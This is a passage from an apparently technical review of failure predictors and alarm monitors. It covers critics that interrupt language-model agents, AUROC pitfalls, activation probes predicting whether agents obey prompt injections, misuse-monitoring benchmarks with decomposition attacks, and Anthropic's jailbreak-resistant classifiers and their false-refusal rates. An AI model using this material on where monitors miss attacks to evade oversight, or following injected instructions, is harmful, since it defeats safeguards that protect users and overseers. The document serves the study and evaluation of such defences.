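| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

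No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax lost at least 25 points on both, so interruption must have disrupted at least 40% of its successes on HotPotQA, and more if it also recovered any failures. MiniMax left 46.1% of HotPotQA questions unanswered, up from 3.3%, because repeated interruptions used up its allowed steps.

The critic hurt MiniMax much more than GLM, though it interrupted them about equally often. Without recalibration, it interrupted GLM 2.5 times per task and MiniMax 2.8 times. With rollback, GLM's success rate on HotPotQA stayed the same while MiniMax's fell by 26 points. This is the best evidence for Vasudev and colleagues' main claim, that the outcome depends heavily on how an agent reacts to being interrupted. Their explanation of MiniMax's losses is less convincing. They report 7.3 disruptions for every recovery, but their combined counts for HotPotQA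 and GAIA are 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, which would imply almost no loss.

Qwen's 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld is the only statistically significant improvement (p = 0.014). But it comes from the best of four versions, and multiplying the p-value by four to correct for this gives 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain only as evidence of the effect's direction.

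### Is the critic or the interruption to blame?

Vasudev and colleagues attribute the additional failures mostly to the interruption. They varied the critic's threshold for Qwen on HotPotQA, using rollback, and also tried interrupting the agent without a critic.

| When the system interrupts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
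| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.4 | 51% |
| Critic, threshold 0.5 | 43% |
| Critic, threshold 0.6 | 51% |
| Critic, threshold 0.7 | 54% |
| Critic, threshold 0.8 | 52% |
| Critic, threshold 0.9 | 48% |

The critic did only two points better than random interruption at the same rate, even though its AUROC for Qwen was 0.98. The differences between thresholds are mostly noise, since the same setup with a threshold of 0.6 averaged 54.7% in the main experiment. But agents did worse with every kind of interruption than with no interruption.

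In every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues analyzed, the critic interrupted the agent during the first steps of a run that would otherwise have succeeded. One question was which star of the television series "Roseanne" appears in the film "Scream 2". The agent had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted it immediately. The agent started searching, the critic interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend never interrupting during the first two steps. But on ALFWorld, allowing only late interruptions removed Qwen's gain from warnings and left rollback below the unaided agent, at 4.3%.

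They also estimated the gain from a perfect failure predictor on HotPotQA. It would interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so d would be zero and the gain would be p × r, or 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. These gains would be modest because the agents rarely recover.

But the same estimate is evidence against the claim that the critic's accuracy is secondary. With a perfect critic, interruption would gain MiniMax 4 points instead of losing it 26. Better prediction could prevent nearly all of the harm from interruption, though it can't add much to the benefit.

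The critic was also far less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In the comparison with 11 disruptions, it interrupted 78 of the 100 runs at least three times. The unaided agent had failed on 42 questions, so the critic raised false alarms on at least 36 of the 58 questions (62%) that the agent had answered correctly alone. A critic can have a high AUROC and still raise this many false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold chosen for interrupting.

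Instead of interrupting the agent, a developer can let it finish two runs and keep the better result (best-of-n with n = 2). With a perfect judge, this would gain 11.0 points for Qwen, 6.7 for GLM and 11.0 for MiniMax. (The paper's text gives a range of 11 to 17 points, which exceeds the figures in its table.) Real judges are much worse. When only one of the two runs had succeeded, the critic picked it in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

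### What a 50-task pilot can detect

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic. Their own pilot used Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time, and interruption recovered 12% of the failures but disrupted 56% of the successes. The threshold is

0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

The failure rate was above this threshold, so the rule recommended interruption. The expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

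These rates fit 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes, assuming three runs per task as in the main experiments. The estimate of d comes from 16 successful runs, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 33% to 77%. If each of the 25 outcomes the critic changed were equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur 23% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because runs of the same task are not independent.

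In the full evaluation on 202 tasks, the effect was in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted. Qwen's failure rate was 94%, and the pilot's values of r and d predict a gain of about 8 points at that rate. Rollback gained 1.1 points with recalibration and 2.1 without.

Part of the problem is that agents are inconsistent even when nobody interrupts them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but its chance of solving the same task five times in a row averaged 15.5%. Some "recoveries" and "disruptions" would therefore have happened without a critic. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because any interruption changes what follows.

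The best-of-two estimate suggests roughly how often this happens. Qwen answered 57% of HotPotQA questions in one run and 68% in at least one of two. If both runs were unaided, 11% of questions went from failure to success on the second run and another 11% went from success to failure. An "interruption" that did nothing would therefore appear to recover 26% of failures and disrupt 19% of successes. The threshold would be 43%, exactly the agent's failure rate. So r and d depend on the tasks as well as on the interruption, and a threshold from one set of tasks may not apply to another. Vasudev and colleagues also warn against applying estimates from one domain to another.

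These chance changes cancel out on average in the overall success rate, but they make small effects hard to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point gain takes about nine full runs of their 500-task benchmark for each agent. A 50-task pilot can't confirm a gain that small, but it can reveal severe harm. For example, a loss as large as MiniMax's on HotPotQA would mean about 13 fewer tasks solved out of 50.

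The ratio d/r is also easy to misapply, because Vasudev and colleagues use it in two senses. They advise against interruption when d/r exceeds 1, and report that d/r was below 1 whenever interruption helped on ALFWorld. The ALFWorld statement uses counts, and the pilot's 9 disruptions and 16 recoveries do give a ratio below 1. But d and r are defined as rates, and the pilot's rates were 56% for d and 12% for r, a ratio of 4.7. A developer who followed the advice using rates would have rejected interruption in a case where the rule accepted it.

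### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor with a high AUROC may only be recognizing hard tasks, without being able to tell when a run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9.

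Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful runs gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor orders them correctly. In one pair, the reverse is true, and the predictor gets the order wrong. The remaining 18 pairs compare two runs of the same task, which have equal scores and count half. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, although the predictor can't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

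In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs are of the same task by the same agent, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × between-task AUROC

A predictor that uses only the task always has a within-task AUROC of 0.5. In large benchmarks, w is tiny. More than 99.93% of the pairs in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data compared different tasks or agents, so the pooled AUROC barely reflected differences between runs of the same task by the same agent. On one set of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate for each task and agent had a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

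Early in a run, monitors that read the runs did little better than chance within a task, with an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55. It rose to 0.65 after 20 turns on the same coding data, and was higher for weaker agents. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, had found the same pattern in models solving mathematics problems. A classifier reading a model's activations after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 but a within-problem AUROC of 0.496. When a benchmark has only one attempt per problem, w is zero, and the pooled figure can't separate the two abilities.

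Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful for deciding how to allocate compute. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens, an agent that favored tasks it was likely to solve with few tokens completed 162 tasks, while one that took tasks in rotation completed 53. Stopping runs that a monitor predicted would fail did not help. In one set of replays, stopping early helped only once within-task AUROC reached 0.84 with a 10-million-token budget, or 0.93 with 5 million. These thresholds are for abandoning a run to save tokens, so they don't apply directly to rollbacks and warnings.

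Vasudev and colleagues' AUROC of 0.94 is also a pooled figure. Its 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks, and they didn't report how well the critic separated good and bad runs of the same task. The critic may have learned mainly which questions were hard. That would still help it choose where to interrupt, but it wouldn't help it recognize when an agent was about to answer a hard question correctly.

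### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Measuring the critic's accuracy again after deployment wouldn't show whether it helps or harms, because an interruption that ruins a run also makes the prediction of failure correct. In medicine, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can predict as well after deployment as before, or better, while its use harms patients.

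Their example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. The hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping.

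Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumor. Radiotherapy makes no difference to slow-growing tumors but raises survival with fast-growing ones from 20% to 40%.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Total deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumors treated | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |

With only two possible predictions, the AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing ones. Both shares are 60% before the change, so the AUROC is 0.60. Afterwards, they are 60/80 and 80/120, which average 0.71, so the model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients die.

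The general proof works the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that the model divides patients into two groups, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under the new policy, doctors treat only the group with the better predicted survival. If they previously treated everyone, the only change is that the other group goes untreated. If the treatment was helping that group, its survival falls further below the treated group's, and the AUROC rises. The result doesn't depend on the model's initial accuracy.

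A predictor can also become less accurate because using it helps people. Suppose a model predicts patients' risk of a heart attack, and doctors start giving the high-risk patients an effective drug that no one received before. If the drug brings those patients' risk closer to everyone else's, the model's AUROC falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw the model.

Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumors, but only 20% of those patients now survive, so its predictions are now wrong. They would also be wrong if the new policy had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes. Such a model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes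 no difference.

A harmful policy can also prevent people from collecting evidence against it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a model used to deny a form of life support to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the technology improves enough to save those patients, nobody will find out, because they no longer receive it.

### Measuring the effect of intervening

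A failure predictor estimates how a patient will do under the usual treatment, or how an agent will do if left alone. Deciding whether to intervene requires knowing how much intervening would change the outcome. The patients with the worst outlook may benefit most, as in the radiotherapy example, or not at all, and the same is true of agents. A model could therefore predict perfectly which runs will fail and still be useless for choosing which ones to interrupt.

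Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend testing a prediction model in a cluster randomized trial. Researchers give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable, because other practices may change at the same time. Developers who want a model to guide treatment can also train it to predict the treatment's effect, using data from randomized trials or observational data that records every factor influencing both treatment and outcome.

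Unlike doctors, agent developers can run the same task with and without an interruption. They can also copy an agent's state when the critic raises an alarm, then continue several copies with the interruption and several without. Averaging over the copies would separate the effect of the interruption from chance, and developers could use the results to train a critic to predict which runs would benefit from being interrupted. Where copying is impossible, as when an agent sends an email or makes a purchase, developers can have the system ignore a random subset of the critic's alarms, then compare the outcomes of those runs with the outcomes of the interrupted ones.

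## Activation monitors held to a false-alarm budget

An operator can handle only so many alarms, even where acting on them helps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Xueping Gao, 2026) tested monitors of a language model's activations at false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%. Monitors with an AUROC above 0.9 missed at least a fifth of the cases they should have flagged, and one of them missed every case at the 5% budget.

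### Four tasks with the threshold fixed in advance

Gao set each monitor's threshold on a separate calibration set of harmless cases and did not change it afterwards. Choosing the threshold on the test data would have made the monitors look better than they would be in practice.

The audit covers four tasks. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor should flag messages about high-stakes situations. In the LASR dataset, it should predict whether a model is about to refuse a request. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor should predict whether the agent will follow those instructions. In ST-WebAgentBench, it should predict whether an agent will fail at a task in a web application.

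| Task and monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, activations and text | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR, activations and text | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activations | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
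| AgentDojo, last-token activations and text | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last-token activations | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

Activations helped on the first two tasks. On Models Under Pressure, adding them to a text-only monitor raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but at the 5% false-alarm budget it raised the share of high-stakes messages caught from 38% to 64%. A small difference in AUROC can therefore come with a large difference in detection. On AgentDojo, activations added nothing measurable. At the 10% budget, the text-only monitor caught the same 22 of 38 bad cases as the combined one and raised just as many false alarms.

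The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of those 38 cases at the 5% budget. The AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts by the agent, while the detection rate counts cases of up to ten attempts each, so the two figures use different units. Gao had also decided before starting to require at least 40 bad cases, and therefore classes the AgentDojo results as insufficiently supported.

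### Thresholds that count towards AUROC but never get used

AUROC measures the area under the whole ROC curve, but an operator with a 5% false-alarm budget can use only the part where the false-positive rate is at most 5%. A monitor that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 5%, then catches everything, has an AUROC of 0.95 but is useless within the budget. A monitor that scores 60% of bad cases above every harmless case, and ranks the other 40% randomly among the harmless cases, has an AUROC of only 0.80 but catches 62% of bad cases at the 5% budget.

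Partial AUROC measures the area under only the part of the ROC curve that an operator can use. Gao trained a LASR monitor to maximize this area for false-positive rates up to 10%. At the 10% budget, the detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so anyone choosing by full AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that budget.

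Gao calls this result exploratory because the test results were already known when Gao tried the new objective. A version that Gao specified separately for the 5% budget lowered the detection rate from 71.9% to 57.4%. The example shows that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions, but not that training on partial AUROC reliably produces better monitors.

### Why a 5% budget needs 59 harmless cases

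How far a threshold can be trusted depends on the harmless cases used to calibrate it. The strictest threshold that still allows some alarms flags a case only if it scores above every calibration case. This threshold exceeds a 5% false-alarm budget only if all the calibration cases came from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless cases. With m independent cases, the chance of this is 0.95^m, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. At least 59 cases are therefore needed for 95% confidence that the threshold meets the budget. The same calculation gives the minimum for other budgets.

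| False-alarm budget | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few for either of Gao's false-alarm budgets. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm, so reporting its 0% false-positive rate as a success would have been misleading.

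Having just enough harmless cases to set a threshold also lowers the detection rate. Models Under Pressure had 69, so the threshold for the 5% budget was the highest of their 69 scores. On average, only one in 70 new harmless cases exceeds such a threshold, and in the test 0.7% did. The looser threshold for the 10% budget caught 74% of high-stakes messages with 2.3% false alarms, so a threshold that used the full 5% would have caught at least 74%. Part of the gap between an AUROC of 0.957 and a detection rate of 64% therefore comes from the small calibration set, not from the monitor.

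More data would have helped less on LASR, which had 372 harmless cases for calibration. When Gao dropped the 95% confidence requirement, the activation monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget rose only from 72% to 75%. Gao attributes most of the remaining misses to overlap between the bad cases and the highest-scoring harmless ones.

### Ten chances to raise a false alarm

A monitor that checks an agent at every step has many chances to be wrong about the same task. If each harmless step has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

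1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

If a monitor has a 5% false-positive rate per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a twenty-step task is 64%. Keeping that chance within 5% for a ten-step task would require a per-step rate of about 0.5%. Real steps are rarely independent, though. With a 5% per-step rate over ten steps, the false-positive rate for a whole task can range from 5%, if the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, to 50%, if no task sets it off more than once. The per-step rate doesn't determine where in this range a monitor falls, so Gao argues for calibrating on whole tasks.

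Gao's AgentDojo results show how much this choice matters. An AgentDojo case counts as a false alarm if any of the agent's safe attempts triggers the monitor, and as caught if any unsafe attempt does. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten. Gao set a separate threshold for each version, and with ten attempts the threshold depended on the highest score among many safe attempts. The comparison is rough because more attempts also increase the number of bad cases.

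### Thresholds that do not carry over

The 59-case rule assumes that harmless cases in use resemble those in the calibration set, but on AgentDojo they did not. At the 10% budget, the last-token monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases and the combined monitor on 15. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would have raised 14 or more false alarms only 0.17% of the time. At the same budget, the monitor that averaged activations raised no false alarms but caught only 4 of 38 bad cases. Its threshold was too strict for the test cases, which helps explain why it caught nothing at the 5% budget.

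An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate on some tasks. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor flagged 2 of 75 harmless cases, but both were in tasks set in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14%.

Industrial alarms have the same problem. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Detectors that did well on one tended to do well on the other, but they did not fire at the same rate on both. A test on another system may therefore help an operator choose a detector, but the operator still has to set its threshold on local data.

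### One correct alarm in 79

AUROC, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate do not depend on how common bad cases are, but the reviewers' workload does. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are bad, and a monitor catches 64% of bad requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. It produces 64 hits and 4,995 false alarms, so only one flag in 79 is correct. If each review takes five minutes, the 5,059 flags take about 420 hours. A team that can review only 500 flags needs a false-positive rate below 0.5%.

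Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, argue that review capacity should determine the false-alarm budget. They built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, some under attack, and compared monitors by the share of harmful transcripts caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They avoid the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and so depends on how common harmful transcripts are. One of their monitors caught 95.6% of one type of attack. If it used the whole 10% budget on equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, its precision would be 91% and its F1 score 0.93. With one harmful transcript in 1,000, its precision would be 0.9% and its F1 score 0.02.

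### Net benefit

A budget limits false alarms but doesn't show whether a few more hits would justify exceeding it. Medical researchers compare the two directly with net benefit, a concept from utility theory on which Vickers and Elkin based a method called decision curve analysis in 2006. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula in terms of counts:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

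Here n is the number of cases, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which the decision-maker would act. Someone who would investigate any request with at least a 2% chance of being bad accepts up to 49 false alarms for each hit, so each false alarm counts as 1/49 of a hit. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes usefulness, which net benefit measures, from accuracy, which the ROC curve measures.

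The table compares two invented monitors that can only flag a request or let it pass. As before, 100 of the 100,000 requests are bad. The last two rows multiply net benefit by 100,000, so one unit is one hit.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests caught | 90% | 50% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 5% | 0.1% |
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.75 |
| Hits | 90 | 50 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 100 |
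| Net benefit if a hit is worth 49 false alarms | −11.9 | 48.0 |
| Net benefit if a hit is worth 199 false alarms | 64.9 | 49.5 |

Monitor A has a much higher AUROC than the other monitor, but when a hit is worth 49 false alarms, its net benefit is negative, so using it is worse than having no monitor. Monitor A catches 40 more bad requests than the other monitor but raises 4,895 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only when a hit is worth more than about 122 false alarms.

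The drawback is that someone has to choose the exchange rate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes the usual solution, which is to calculate net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities and compare the model with treating everyone and treating no one. This can help people choose between models when the usual statistics don't settle the choice. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models for predicting prostate cancer. One had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor could not decide which to use from either statistic alone.

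Net benefit also assumes that a hit does some good. Gao did not measure what happens after an alarm, and the interruptions in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments often did harm.

### Monitors with no usable threshold

Some monitors cannot meet a low false-alarm budget unless they flag nothing. The monitors in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark are language models that read the transcript and rate how suspicious it is from 1 to 10. If a monitor gives the top score to 25% of harmless transcripts, every threshold that flags anything flags at least 25% of them. If it also gives the top score to every harmful transcript, its AUROC is a respectable 0.875, but it has no usable threshold at a 10% budget.

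One monitor read the whole conversation and rated the intent behind the tasks. It had an AUROC of 0.960 on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Its AUROC on prompt injection was 0.521, and no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%. When Pramod and colleagues told a monitor that also read the whole conversation to rate only the agent's actions, the AUROC on prompt injection rose to 0.985 and the detection rate to 99.7%.

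The difference arises because the harmless transcripts in the injection test also contain the attacker's instructions, but the agent ignores them. A monitor that reacts to malicious text therefore flags both harmless and harmful transcripts.

An activation probe can detect an attack without reliably predicting whether it will succeed. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested a probe trained to separate unsafe runs from all others. The probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting whether an agent had seen an injected instruction, but only 0.629 for predicting whether an agent that had seen one would obey it. A threshold that perfectly separated attacked runs from clean ones would have flagged all 99 runs in which the agent resisted the attack, or 71% of the 139 safe runs. A probe trained only on attacked runs predicted obedience with an AUROC of 0.853, about the same as the 0.855 from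 a simple classifier based on word counts.

Harmless test cases can also be too easy. Pramod and colleagues made versions of their decomposition transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the language models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these versions, even at thresholds that met the 10% false-alarm budget on ordinary harmless transcripts. Pramod and colleagues also chose thresholds on the same harmless transcripts they used for evaluation, so their detection rates are more optimistic than Gao's.

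Timing also matters. Pramod and colleagues counted how often a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. On decomposition attacks, the best monitor's first flag fell in this window in 50% of harmful transcripts, although it flagged 93% of them at some point. Most of its other first flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

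### Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic has published test scores and figures from live traffic for safeguards that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the model's answer as the model generates it.

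Hired testers attacked the first prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts in a held-out test set, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 conversations from live traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both versions resisted attacks well, but only the second had a refusal rate low enough for it to go into service.

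Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs. Their "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. The two-stage version uses a smaller classifier to select the exchanges that need the larger one. The final version uses an activation probe for that selection and averages the probe's score with the classifier's.

| Design | Compute, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
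|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. With the same thresholds, the designs refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live requests. Both rates were below the 0.1% target, by less than a factor of three, but the WildChat test didn't show that one design would refuse live requests at almost twice the rate of the other.

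Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the final system's 0.050% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which had a rate of 0.38% in 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which had a rate of 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused less than the final system. The saving in compute is much clearer, since the final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

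The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, slightly more than Gao's stricter budget. That rate is practical because an escalated request only gets a second check by a classifier. If people had to review the escalated requests instead, they would have to read 5,500 of every 100,000. A false-alarm budget therefore depends on what the system does with a flag. Kramár and colleagues found a similar advantage in tests with Gemini, where a probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone.

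However, the test data overstated the savings. On a fixed set of attempted jailbreaks, the probe and classifier together were more robust than the classifier alone, at a hundredth of the cost. On live traffic, running the classifier on 5.5% of requests costs about an eighteenth as much as running it on all of them. The difference may simply be because the developers chose a more cautious threshold for live use.

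The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on refusals. The final design had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the final and oldest designs were equally easy to break, a split at least as favorable to the final design as 1 discovery to 13 would occur about 15% of the time, given the number of attempts on each. The programmes also differed in their questions and rewards. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, although no participant in the programme had.

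The 0.050% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, which normally means that classifiers score real requests without acting on them. This figure is an upper limit on the false-refusal rate, because some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. The deployment can't show how many harmful requests the classifiers missed, because nobody labelled the requests they didn't flag.

Anthropic has since accepted far more false alarms where it considers a miss catastrophic. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in cybersecurity, where a new classifier stopped a reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests.

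Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August a retrained classifier had cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful requests, but it gives no detection rate before or after the change. Without those rates, outsiders can see how much less the safeguard now disrupts ordinary users, but can't calculate its net benefit.

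## Self-driving software judged by what the car does

Since at least 2020, researchers have tried to score self-driving software in ways that account for the consequences of its errors. A self-driving car typically has a detector that finds nearby objects in the sensor data, a prediction module that forecasts where they will move, and a planner that chooses the car's path. An error by the detector affects the car only through the planner.

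### A missed car ahead and a missed car behind

The usual score for a detector is average precision. A program matches each detected object to a real one if the two overlap enough or their centers are sufficiently close. It then counts matches, misses and false detections at different confidence thresholds, and computes the area under the precision-recall curve. The average over object types is the mean average precision (mAP).

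This calculation ignores where an object is relative to the car. If a detector misses one of 20 vehicles, its recall is 95% whether the missed vehicle is braking just ahead of the car or stopped behind it.

The public driving dataset nuScenes uses a more elaborate measure, the nuScenes Detection Score. Half of it is mAP, and the other half measures how accurately the detector estimates properties such as the position, size and speed of the objects it finds. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) deleted the detection of a stationary vehicle that was either in front of a moving car or behind it, and the score did not distinguish the two cases. Another score, which gives nearby objects more weight, did not distinguish them either, because a vehicle 20 meters behind is as near as one 20 meters ahead.

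### Comparing two plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, judged detection errors by how much they changed a planner's output. They ran the same planner once on the real objects and once on the detected ones, then measured how much the two plans differed.

Their planner was a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. It receives a map and the objects from the past two seconds. For a series of moments over about the next four seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimeter square around its current position. The metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

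PKL = sum over future moments of KL(plan from real objects, plan from detected objects)

A perfect detector scores 0. Suppose the planner can only drive on or stop, and assigns these options probabilities of 90% and 10% when given the real objects. A phantom car directly ahead changes the probabilities to 20% and 80%, so the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or 1.15. A phantom 30 meters behind might change them only to 89% and 11%, a divergence of 0.0005. Under mAP, a detector that always made the first error would score about the same as one that always made the second.

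To test the metric, Philion and colleagues added random errors to the real objects in recorded scenes. They chose pairs of error patterns that PKL and the nuScenes score ranked in opposite order, and asked crowd workers which pattern in each pair was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers chose the pattern that PKL ranked as worse 79% of the time.

In the study, PKL was closer to people's intuitions where the two scores conflicted. But some workers seem to have misunderstood the task. One wrote that the car "runs into an object", apparently mistaking a detection error for a collision. The study measured how dangerous people thought the errors were, not how a car drove with either set of errors.

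### Weighting errors by their influence on the plan

PKL can't separate the detector's faults from the planner's, since a better planner might handle a detection error that this one can't. Ivanovic and Pavone raised this objection in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) and proposed an alternative for prediction modules. They extended it to detectors the same year in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*.

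They replaced the planner with a cost function, a formula that penalizes things such as leaving the lane, steering sharply or coming close to others. They chose its coefficients so that minimizing the cost would reproduce recorded driving. The gradient of the cost with respect to another road user's predicted position then shows how sensitive the car's plan is to that prediction. The planning-informed metric uses this sensitivity as a weight:

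planning-informed error = (1/N) × sum over road users of f × error

Here N is the number of other road users, and the error can be any standard measure, such as the average distance between the predicted and actual paths. Each road user's weight f grows with the size of the gradient. In one version, f is 1 plus that road user's share of the total gradient.

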